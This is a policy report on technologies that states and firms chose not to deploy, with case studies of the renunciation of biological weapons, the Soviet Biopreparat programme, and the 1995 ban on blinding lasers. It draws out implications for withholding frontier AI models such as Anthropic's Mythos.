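# Technologies that firms and states chose not to deploy, and what the record implies for frontier AI

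## What counts as choosing not to deploy

Non-deployment is a decision not to put into use a capability that the decision-maker has or could readily build. Governments have made such decisions about weapons, scientists about medical techniques, and companies about software. Some developers of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, now finish a system and then decline to offer it to the public. Earlier refusals provide some evidence of how long such decisions can last and what sustains them.

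Technologies that someone chose not to deploy are hard to pick out from those that went unused for other reasons. Almost everything that could exist does not, so a list of unused technologies would be endless, and most would be on it for mundane reasons. Some inventions failed, while others worked but lost money or attracted no interest. *Technically Lost*, from the newsletter criticalmaas, gives the example of "grave torpedoes", explosives that people in the 1880s put in coffins to deter grave robbers. These fell out of use because the market for them disappeared, not because anyone renounced them.

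### A test for genuine cases

A case counts as restraint only if the actor could have deployed the technology, had a reason to deploy it, and held back for a reason other than the immediate cost to itself.

Political scientists choose cases by a rule similar to the requirement of ability. Researchers who want to explain revolutions also need cases in which no revolution happened, and there are many. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz, 2004) advises them to use only the cases in which the outcome was possible. The United States in 1900 had no social revolution, but it is a poor test of theories about revolutions because none was in prospect. Similarly, a country without a chemical industry provides no evidence about restraint in making nerve gas.

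The incentive to deploy matters for a similar reason. A state gives up nothing by declining a weapon with no military use, and the same is true of a firm that declines a product with no customers.

The condition about motive decides most cases and is the hardest to apply. Immediate cost means the money, labour and risk of failure that the actor would itself bear in using the technology. Fear of harming other people, moral objections, treaties, laws, the prospect of retaliation and worry about reputation all count as different reasons. Several of these are self-interested, but they still count because other people can deliberately create or strengthen them, as anyone hoping to bring about restraint would need to do. Where motives are mixed, it helps to ask whether the actor would probably have gone ahead if immediate cost had been the only objection. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies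 not pursued* uses a similar but narrower rule, which covers only worries about downsides that will not soon fall on the decision-maker.

### The forms restraint takes

The same technology can pass through more than one of these forms.

| Form | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The actor keeps a capability out of everyone else's hands | Google built face search and did not release it |
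| Moratorium | A pause on an activity, announced as temporary | Leading scientists asked colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos while safety questions stayed open |
| Pre-emptive ban | A legal prohibition that comes before wide use | States outlawed blinding lasers before any army had used them in war |
| Staged release | Publication in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many | OpenAI published smaller versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 before the full one |
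| Restricted access | Supply to vetted users only | Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026 |

A moratorium may have an exit condition, meaning a stated event or test that would end it, or it may be open-ended. No form of non-deployment necessarily stops a developer from using its own system. When a company withholds a model from the public but uses it for its own work, this is called internal deployment, and outsiders usually cannot observe it.

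Not deploying is also different from not developing and from not publishing. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the American hydrogen bomb, had plans for a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. It was never built, according to Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), so this was a decision not to develop. Anthropic's model Mythos already worked when the company refused to release it to the public, which was a decision not to deploy. Anthropic also made a decision not to publish. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Mythos found critical faults in every widely used operating system and web browser, nearly all of them still unpatched, and the company disclosed only a fraction of them.

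The distinction matters because some of these decisions can be undone faster than others. A state that never developed a weapon may need years to build one if it changes its mind, while a company with a finished model can release it the same day. A finding stays secret only until someone else makes it, and even announcing restraint reveals that the capability is achievable. Maas mentions the common view that the American thermonuclear test of 1952 spurred on the Soviet bomb project by showing that such a device was possible. In this report, replication lag is the time between when one actor decides to withhold a capability and when another offers an equivalent. Defection is using or releasing a capability that others are withholding.

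### Maas's survey

Maas, an AI governance researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defines restraint in *Paths Untaken* as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. This is broader than non-deployment because it includes decisions not to build a technology at all, and narrower because it excludes temporary pauses. Maas wrote against the widespread assumption that somebody will build any technology that promises enough military or commercial advantage, and that anyone who abstains hands the lead to a less scrupulous rival.

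Maas's examples fall into two groups. The first is long delays. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors did not invest in mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. The second group is technologies that people envisaged and then deliberately dropped. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early relative of the internet. In a forum comment, Maas said his full list had about 160 candidate cases, with his subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to artificial general intelligence. He added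 that many of them needed much further investigation.

The flying shuttle fails the test above because, on Maas's account, nobody had seen the opportunity, and people cannot decline an option that has not occurred to them. He attributes the end of French hovertrains to conflicts of interest within the state elite, and the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to a mixture of risk and cost. American weather control in the Vietnam era is a better candidate, since treaties ended it. Investors could have built the sawmills and stood to gain from them, but held back to comply with a law they wrongly believed existed. That case arguably meets all three conditions, and it suggests that a mistaken belief about the law can restrain people as a real law would.

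Maas found that genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure explained the outcome "in a few cases" on his list. In others, the cause was infighting, political instability, diplomatic haggling or a judgment that the technology would not work. He concluded that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than a calculation of rational interests would predict and better than people at the time often expected.

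He also thinks the true number is higher than any list shows, because lists can include only publicly documented decisions. Nobody has reason to ask whether a technology that is absent today was ever a real option. People remember new weapons and failed treaties better than proposals that nobody built, which end up in footnotes. And when a state did turn down a promising technology, later readers tend not to count it, because they assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

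Most of this is persuasive that the record understates restraint, but it doesn't show by how much, so it can't support any particular estimate of how common restraint is. There is also an opposite bias, because people who look for examples of restraint will find things that resemble it. Maas drew only a modest lesson for AI. Several conditions that seem to have favoured restraint by a single actor are weak or missing for AI: a long development period with no profitable product along the way, one institution in control of the whole technology, and strong public aversion. The Verfassungsblog essay treats restraint as a backup strategy worth studying but doesn't offer a plan for it.

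### The electric car

When the essay appeared on a discussion forum, a reader, Gietelink Oldenziel, objected that it did not separate cases with contingent historical or cultural causes from cases with technical, economic or military ones. If most of the 160 cases are in the second group, the list documents good engineering judgment and has little to do with restraint. His example was the electric car. American buyers in the 1900s had a real choice between electric and petrol cars, and Maas had attributed the electric car's decline to taste, since petrol cars seemed more masculine and suited a wish to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel found this "deeply deeply implausible" and thought weak batteries were the likelier cause. He pointed to a graph showing that the energy density of lithium-ion batteries rose from 80 to about 300 watt-hours per kilogram after the early 1990s.

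Another reader answered that the two kinds of cause cannot be separated. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and needed no hand crank, so the cultural judgment rested on technical facts. Gietelink Oldenziel asked for numbers to support this explanation but received none.

Quantitative work by economic historians supports neither side's explanation. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models to estimate what drove manufacturers' choice between petrol and electricity, and found that the slow spread of electricity grids had a key effect. Their popular account in Scientific American, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, reports that electric cars cost more than petrol cars but not relative to their performance, and that they averaged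 about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. In Taalbi and Nielsen's simulations, grids that arrived 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, above all in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, gives the electric share as 68 to 79 percent had grids arrived 20 years earlier. Because that range comes from a simulation, it deserves less trust than the finding that infrastructure mattered.

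Gietelink Oldenziel was probably wrong about the battery, but right that the electric car is not a case of choosing not to deploy. Nobody decided to hold it back. Private utilities were slow to wire households because the household market was unprofitable, carmakers adapted to the grid they had, and by the 1910s the industry was locked into petrol cars. Immediate cost explains the whole sequence. The objection does not rule out the weather weapons or the abandoned nuclear programmes, but it does mean that the 160 cases are leads to follow up.

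A different comment on the same essay may be a more serious objection. Many of the examples are setbacks in one or two countries, and few people doubt that policy can slow a technology in one country. A list of national decisions does not answer the harder question of whether restraint ever delayed a technology worldwide.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

Even a case that passes the test rests on poor evidence, partly because secret decisions leave little or no record. Governments make much of their weapons policy in secret, and a decision not to build something leaves no object to find. Institutions can lose knowledge even of things they did build. American weapons makers lost the method for making FOGBANK, a highly classified material in nuclear warheads, and had to re-engineer it in the early 2000s, as criticalmaas recounts. A memo rejecting a weapon is even less likely to survive. Scholars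 have not searched very hard either, and Turnheim and van Lente (2023) observe in *Technologies in Decline* that research on technology has mostly tried to explain how novelty emerges.

Secrecy or inattention can hide a decision not to deploy a technology, and can also hide deployment that continues despite such a decision. After a public outcry, the American government cut its funding for cloud seeding, which means treating clouds to produce rain, and eventually gave it up. But the researcher Zahar Koretsky found that the cut had little effect on small-scale seeding against drought. In Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, he says, "While in the US cloud seeding was abandoned, it somehow still exists."

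Companies pose the opposite problem, because they have reasons to advertise their caution. A firm that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how powerful the product is. Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the Mythos announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else". *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that other sceptics wondered whether Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who would want the model. Anthropic said that its motive was purely safety. If the sceptics were right about capacity, the case fails the test, because a shortage of capacity is a cost to the firm itself. The danger was real, though. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time against weak defences,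 and no model could complete such tasks before April 2025. A firm can withhold a product that is dangerous and also benefit commercially from doing so. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* makes roughly that point, arguing that the company's actions are understandable but its way of justifying them is unusual.

A firm or state may later reverse a decision not to deploy, so a case's classification can depend on when it is recorded. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not release Mythos to the public. On 9 June, just over a week after confidentially filing to go public, it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). In a survey written in May, the restraint would have appeared intact. Statisticians call such observations censored,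 meaning that the restraint has lasted at least until the time of writing but its final length is unknown. Counting every unfinished case as a success makes restraint look more reliable than it is. Leaving unfinished cases out makes it look shorter-lived, because the longest-lasting cases are the most likely to be still running.

### The eight cases

This report compares eight cases: biological weapons, blinding lasers, edited human embryos, face search, the language and image models that developers held back between 2019 and 2023, voice cloning, military uses of AI, and the AI models and findings restricted in 2026. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) describes seven ways of choosing cases. This report uses the one called "diverse", which means covering the range of variation on the points of interest. The actors are states, firms and scientists,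 and the restraints ranged from laws to mere company policies. Some restraints held, some broke down, and some were ended by those who had imposed them.

The eight cases are not a random sample, and no complete list exists to draw one from. All eight left a public record, which favours decisions that people debated openly over those that an official or executive made quietly. Five concern AI, because the question is most pressing there now. The share of the eight that held therefore doesn't show how often restraint holds in general. A single well-documented case can still answer a narrower question, such as whether a treaty without inspections is enough to keep a state from secretly building a banned weapon.

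## Biological weapons: renounced by the United States, secretly built by the Soviet Union

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking any other country to do the same. The main treaty against them, signed in 1972, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly built the weapons on a larger scale than before.

The United States still had a working biological weapons programme a week before President Nixon renounced the weapons. On 18 November 1969 General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon and the National Security Council that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could go into production within 30 days, but would take two to three years to restart if the government closed it. He said agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. Nixon had opened the discussion by calling it "a difficult and unpleasant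 subject about which we have little real knowledge", according to the minutes reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014).

### The review of 1969

On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for a review of chemical and biological warfare because he expected criticism of both programmes to grow. Wampler's guide to the declassified papers, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), attributes much of that criticism to the Vietnam War, where American forces were using tear gas and herbicides. Meanwhile, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, was sending Kissinger studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little use. Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May.

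By October the staff of the National Security Council had reduced the question to four options: keep a full capability, keep only agents that incapacitate, keep research for both attack and defence, or keep research for defence alone. They favoured the last, mostly on military grounds. Nobody could reliably predict the weapons' effects or confine them to a target. The weapons were also too slow for retaliation, because a country would need time to detect an attack and strike back, and the disease would then need time to take hold. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably have made them redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological agents had "no clearly defined military utility", while keeping them would do serious political damage. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed.

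At the November meeting, Wheeler argued for the Chiefs that the programme was cheap, that no other non-communist country had one, that it was hard to check what an enemy had, and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack. But after Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, questioned the value of retaliating with such slow weapons, Wheeler conceded that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme directed at defence. Laird said that biological weapons did not deter anyone. He mainly wanted to protect chemical weapons, which he thought were a deterrent, and he complained that people who opposed biological weapons went on to oppose chemical ones. He reasoned that giving up the biological weapons might save the chemical ones. The plan did not work very well, since in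 Mauroni's judgment Congress went on treating the two together and modernising the chemical arsenal became much harder.

Nobody at the meeting knew what biological weapons the Soviet Union had. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, had prepared to tell the meeting that knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited". If Nixon had required proof of Soviet restraint first, he would probably never have renounced the weapons. He didn't need that proof because the United States could respond to a biological attack in another way. Wheeler himself said the response would have to be a massive conventional or nuclear one.

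Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in chemical and biological arms control, suggests another plausible motive in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. He thinks American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon with which weak states could offset the American nuclear arsenal. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. On this account, Nixon renounced them to persuade other governments that they were not worth the effort. The declassified papers partly fit this explanation. The Council's staff wrote that virtually any industrial nation could produce the agents. But they also disparaged the weapons' military value in a top secret summary not meant for foreign governments, so their doubts were at least partly sincere.

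Publicity also mattered. Laird told Kissinger by telephone that nobody could support biological warfare, though people could support biological research. Nixon wanted a positive public statement. After the announcement, he had Kissinger brief the White House staff on the achievement, which Nixon said his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have managed.

This case clearly meets two of the three conditions for genuine restraint. The United States could have kept and used the weapons, and it did not give them up to save $7 million a year. The third condition, an incentive to deploy, is more doubtful. If the staff were right that the weapons had little military use, Nixon gave up little. But the Joint Chiefs' initial resistance and the results of the field trials suggest that the weapons were worth something, and the Soviet leadership evidently thought so too. The restraint seems to have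 been real but easy, because a country with a nuclear arsenal needed these weapons less than almost any other country did.

### What the renunciation left open

In his order of 25 November, Nixon renounced lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, told the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks, and confined the programme to defensive research. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out the order, also permitted research into offensive aspects of biological agents where this was necessary to develop a defence. This exception is reasonable, since preparing a vaccine or a detector requires some knowledge of the threat, but it makes it hard for an outsider who sees such research to tell whether the government is obeying the order.

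Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, fell between biological and chemical weapons. The military could have kept them by calling them chemical weapons. Nixon renounced them too in February 1970, after a second review. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits this decision to Meselson alone. He was influential, but he was probably not the only reason for it. Kissinger's staff had studied the question, and the Joint Chiefs saw only one item in the toxin stockpile as worth further research.

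Even the American government did not fully comply with Nixon's ban. In 1975 a Senate investigation led by Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of the president's order. According to Wampler, the stock was enough to sicken or kill millions of people.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but it let states own them, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. In 1969 Britain proposed banning the weapons themselves, and Nixon endorsed the aims of the British draft in the same November order. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, came into force in 1975, and now has more than 180 parties.

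Parties to the Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them in war. The Convention has no list of forbidden organisms, so whether an activity is legal depends mostly on its purpose. A laboratory that may be lawful while it makes vaccines would become unlawful if it used the same staff and cultures to supply an arsenal.

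This makes violations hard to detect. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist, writes on the book site Rorotoko that weapons work, civilian medicine and biological defence share so much equipment, material and knowledge that verification has limited effect. Philip Farley, of the American government's arms control agency, had told the November 1969 meeting that an inspection scheme would be difficult to devise, and the Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. The negotiators therefore left inspection out of the treaty. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

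### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Convention, but its programme "was maintained and expanded in a covert fashion for decades" (Infection Control Today, *TGen NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome Autopsy Specimens*). Within about two years of signing, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Its ordinary medical work gave it good cover. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

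The Soviets may have built their programme partly because they suspected the Americans had never stopped. Wampler reports this suspicion and points to the CIA's secret stock, the difficulty of telling defensive from offensive research, and a retired American general's public remarks in 1964 about using the weapons against the USSR. The CIA stock was revealed in 1975, after Biopreparat was founded, so it cannot explain how Biopreparat began, though it could have helped keep the programme going. Neither side had a way to reassure the other, and the American renunciation did not lead the Soviets to follow.

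In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, died of anthrax. The Soviet military did not tell even local health authorities what had happened, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, although doctors might have saved more patients if they had known. After reports reached the Western press, Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten or handled infected meat. American officials said that spores had escaped from a military laboratory.

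The meat story lasted for more than a decade, and it was credible. Anthrax was endemic among livestock in the region, and animals south of the city had died of it that spring. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account in the United States, reporting 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson and several colleagues heard the presentation and found the account plausible but thought it needed more evidence.

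Meselson had been asking for permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk, and he got it after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes the team's visits in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team reconstructed the outbreak from other evidence. They had a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had used to compensate families. They also read names and dates on gravestones, obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and survivors about where each patient had been in early April 1979.

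They then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent the daytime. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died in six villages further along the same line. Five of the patients neither lived nor normally worked in the area but had attended military reserve classes there, which began on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind had blown along the line only on that Monday between the start of the classes and the first known illness. Meselson and colleagues concluded that an aerosol of anthrax had escaped from the compound that day.

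The map is strong evidence of where the anthrax came from but weaker evidence of a treaty violation, because officials at the compound said they had been developing a vaccine, and a leak from a vaccine laboratory could have produced a similar map. Testimony later settled whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in breach of the Convention, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak, and in May 1992 the press quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause.

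The admission did not bring lasting openness. The head of the committee Yeltsin created to oversee disarmament soon questioned whether the infection had come from the compound. In September 1992, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to suspected sites, but the arrangement lapsed within a few years, and foreigners never inspected the main military laboratories.

### Did the treaty fail?

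Judged by the Soviet case, the Biological Weapons Convention failed. The Soviet Union, a leading party, violated it on an industrial scale for about two decades, and the other parties could not prove it. Beard (2007), in *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes*, calls the Convention "fundamentally flawed" and blames compromises that the great powers made for their own security. South Africa, also a party, ran a secret programme in the 1980s, as did Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it.

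One can also argue that the ban mostly worked. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty meetings for many years, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons did not become as widespread as many commentators had feared, and he gives the Convention a major part of the credit. Tucker (2002), in *In the Shadow of Anthrax*, points to an innate human revulsion against using disease as a weapon. That revulsion cannot be sufficient, since Japan used such weapons in China before and during the Second World War.

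Many industrial states could have built biological weapons and few seem to have done so, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the treaty. In 1969, before the treaty existed, the National Security Council's staff knew of no nation that considered biological weapons important to its security. If most governments did not much want the weapons, most would have abstained without a treaty. The number of abstainers is also uncertain, because secrecy like that around Biopreparat could hide other programmes.

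Both readings are probably right, but for different states. The Convention did not stop a government that wanted the weapons, could hide them and expected its rivals to cheat. For governments with only a weak interest, it made abstaining normal and gave opponents of a programme a legal argument. It had some effect even on the Soviet Union, which had to disguise its work and could not openly threaten anyone with the results, but these limits were worth much less than disarmament.

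### The verification talks

The parties tried to add inspections in the 1990s. A negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group worked on a legally binding protocol, and by 2001 its chairman had a compromise text. States would have declared relevant facilities and accepted visits to randomly chosen ones. They would also have faced short-notice investigations of any site, declared or not, where another party suspected a violation. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, argued that year that the protocol would complement intelligence, military power and diplomacy.

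Most delegations were ready to keep negotiating from the text. But the new administration of George W. Bush reviewed it and found 37 serious problems, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* recounts. American officials said that the protocol would not catch violators, would create a false sense of security, and would burden the American drug industry. They also worried that it would expose business secrets and biodefence research. The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001.

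The first objection has some force, because inspectors on random visits would have struggled to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant, and Biopreparat was designed to exploit that difficulty. But the Sverdlovsk case supports investigations after a suspicious event. A small team used gravestones, interviews and old weather reports to locate the source 13 years after the outbreak, and it had been delayed mainly because it lacked permission to go. The protocol would have given states a right to demand such an investigation.

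The American rejection ended the negotiation because the group worked by consensus. Guthrie notes in *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (CBW Events, 2025) that several delegations wanted to continue without the United States but could not.

In 2022 the parties tried again, setting up a working group to strengthen the Convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, *The eighth session of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the*, 2026), and its seven topics include compliance and verification. This group also needs consensus. Its seventh session ended in December 2025 without a final report, with about half the text agreed. By then, Russia's objections to the rules for observers had reduced the parties' annual meetings to procedural formalities.

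Drafting went faster in 2026. On the second day of the August session the chair, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, reported agreement on 90.6 percent of the text. That figure overstates the progress of the talks, since Meyer had set aside the most divisive subjects and agreement on any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions. The group is designing two new bodies to review scientific developments and promote international cooperation, but neither would carry out inspections.

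The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference to review the Convention. Meyer has warned that decisions may have to be ready for that conference to put into effect immediately. Otherwise they could wait until the next one, in 2032.

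## Blinding lasers: banned before they were used in war

In October 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban is Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that deals with each kind of weapon in a separate protocol. Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the protocol has no inspectors, but its record looks much better. Supporters credit moral revulsion and early action, but armies may simply have had little use for the weapon.

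### What the weapons did to the eye

The eye is vulnerable to lasers because it focuses a visible or near-infrared beam on a small point of the retina, which makes the beam about 100,000 times more intense, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The heat kills that patch of retina. A very short pulse can also burst blood vessels. Even a burn at the edge of the retina can start bleeding that spreads to the centre and blocks vision. Binoculars and gunsights make the injury worse because they gather more light. Doctors could not reverse the damage. Goggles protect only against the wavelengths their makers expected, and one laser can emit several wavelengths.

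By 1995 the United States had prototypes of at least five such weapons. By some estimates it had spent more than $400 million on research and testing, but it had not fully fielded any of them. The Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would mount on an M-16 rifle, was closest to production. The Army described it as a device to find and disrupt enemy optical equipment, but also said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet, or about 900 metres. If an enemy soldier was looking through binoculars, the lenses would have intensified the beam and passed it into the soldier's eyes, leaving the binoculars undamaged.

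The Chinese company Norinco was more open about its product. In spring 1995 it exhibited the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines, with a leaflet that listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the weapon's major uses. The device weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod. Norinco said it could injure the naked eye at a range of two to three kilometres and temporarily blind people at ten kilometres.

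States appear to have banned blinding lasers before any army adopted purpose-built ones as a regular weapon, but lasers may already have injured people's eyes in war. Britain put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq war. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a rangefinder saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and immediately lost sight in his left eye. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reported that the Red Cross counted him among the first known victims of a blinding weapon. But armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and one of those could have caused his injury.

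### From science fiction to a treaty

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and most others thought they were science fiction. Sweden raised the matter at the United Nations that year and the next and met the same indifference. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations, tells this history in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996).

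The ICRC responded by holding four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence. The first asked whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons, and the second studied the technical and medical questions. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead, so the third meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. At the fourth, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already forbade deliberate blinding, but the great majority of participants wanted a specific rule.

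The campaign got its opportunity in 1993, when France requested a conference to review the 1980 treaty. Most governments wanted to use the conference to tighten the rules on landmines, but Sweden pressed until they left room for a new protocol as well. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers and only the United States opposed one outright. Its objection alone could have blocked the ban, because the conference was likely to require consensus.

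Pressure on Washington grew over the following months. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, prompting a high-level Pentagon review. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen had already asked the Clinton administration to back a ban, and in July 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter. The ZM-87 also helped the campaign for a ban. Doswald-Beck writes that the Chinese and American weapons seemed discouraging to campaigners but convinced complacent ministries that the danger was close.

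On 31 August the Pentagon approved a $16.8 million contract for 50 Laser Countermeasure Systems, the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500. The next day the defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and announced support for negotiations. Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but suspected that Perry's staff had chosen the wording of the ban to protect the new weapon. On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to end the programme.

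The conference had opened in Vienna on 25 September. Its German chairman for the laser talks set aside only four half-day sessions. A small group of states settled the hardest wording in private on the evening of 3 October, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. The landmine negotiations broke down, so the conference completed only one of its two main tasks, the laser ban, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998, six months after Hungary became the twentieth state to ratify it.

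### What the four articles leave lawful

Article 1 prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The American delegates said that "specifically designed" already covered a weapon for which blinding was one purpose among several, but the French understood it to mean weapons with no other purpose. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to write the American interpretation into the text by adding "or as one of their combat functions". The article protects the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses. It also forbids states from transferring such weapons to anyone, including armed groups.

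States may still make and store the weapons. Ten delegations wanted to prohibit production. Four delegations objected that a ban on production would require verification, which they had no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that it would need intrusive inspections.

Article 2 covers all other military lasers. States must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid blinding people permanently with them, including by training their troops. An earlier draft would have banned using any laser beam to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder could face war crimes charges. Germany's delegates replied that the conference should worry about potential victims of blinding, not potential war criminals, but the final version addressed the British and American concern by putting the duty on the state.

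Article 3 exempts blinding that is an incidental effect of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. The exemption is easy to apply to electronic cameras, since nobody's eye is behind the lens, but harder to apply to binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding a person through binoculars is deliberate and direct, so the exemption cannot cover it. That interpretation is sensible, but it is not in the article's text, and a government that wanted an anti-optics laser could argue the opposite.

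Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet away to see what others can see from 200. A specialist in laser injuries told delegates that this scale measures blur and suits cataracts better than a destroyed patch of retina. Some delegations still insisted on a figure so they could tell whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

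Dazzlers, lasers meant to blind only for a short time, therefore remain lawful. But Doswald-Beck notes that any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. A laser that burns a person to death is also lawful if its user obeys the general laws of war. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* calls this an apparent anomaly and questions whether law should single out a technology on the basis of one period's science and emotions. It also argues that advances in treating blindness undermine the ICRC's claim that victims could never recover. Human Rights Watch had offered a partial answer to the anomaly in 1995, when it argued that troops who blinded an enemy would probably go on to shoot him, so the weapon would make killing easier rather than replace it.

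### The record since 1995

The first signs were good. The United States cancelled its Laser Countermeasure System, and there were indications that Norinco had taken its laser off the market. The American system was arguably legal under Article 3, because its official purpose was to attack optical equipment, so the United States gave up more than the wording required.

The number of states that have joined is unclear. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), an undated entry in the official treaty list, gives 109 parties. *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) on lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, gives 130. The lower figure is probably the better guide because the United Nations keeps the treaty's official record, but it may be out of date.

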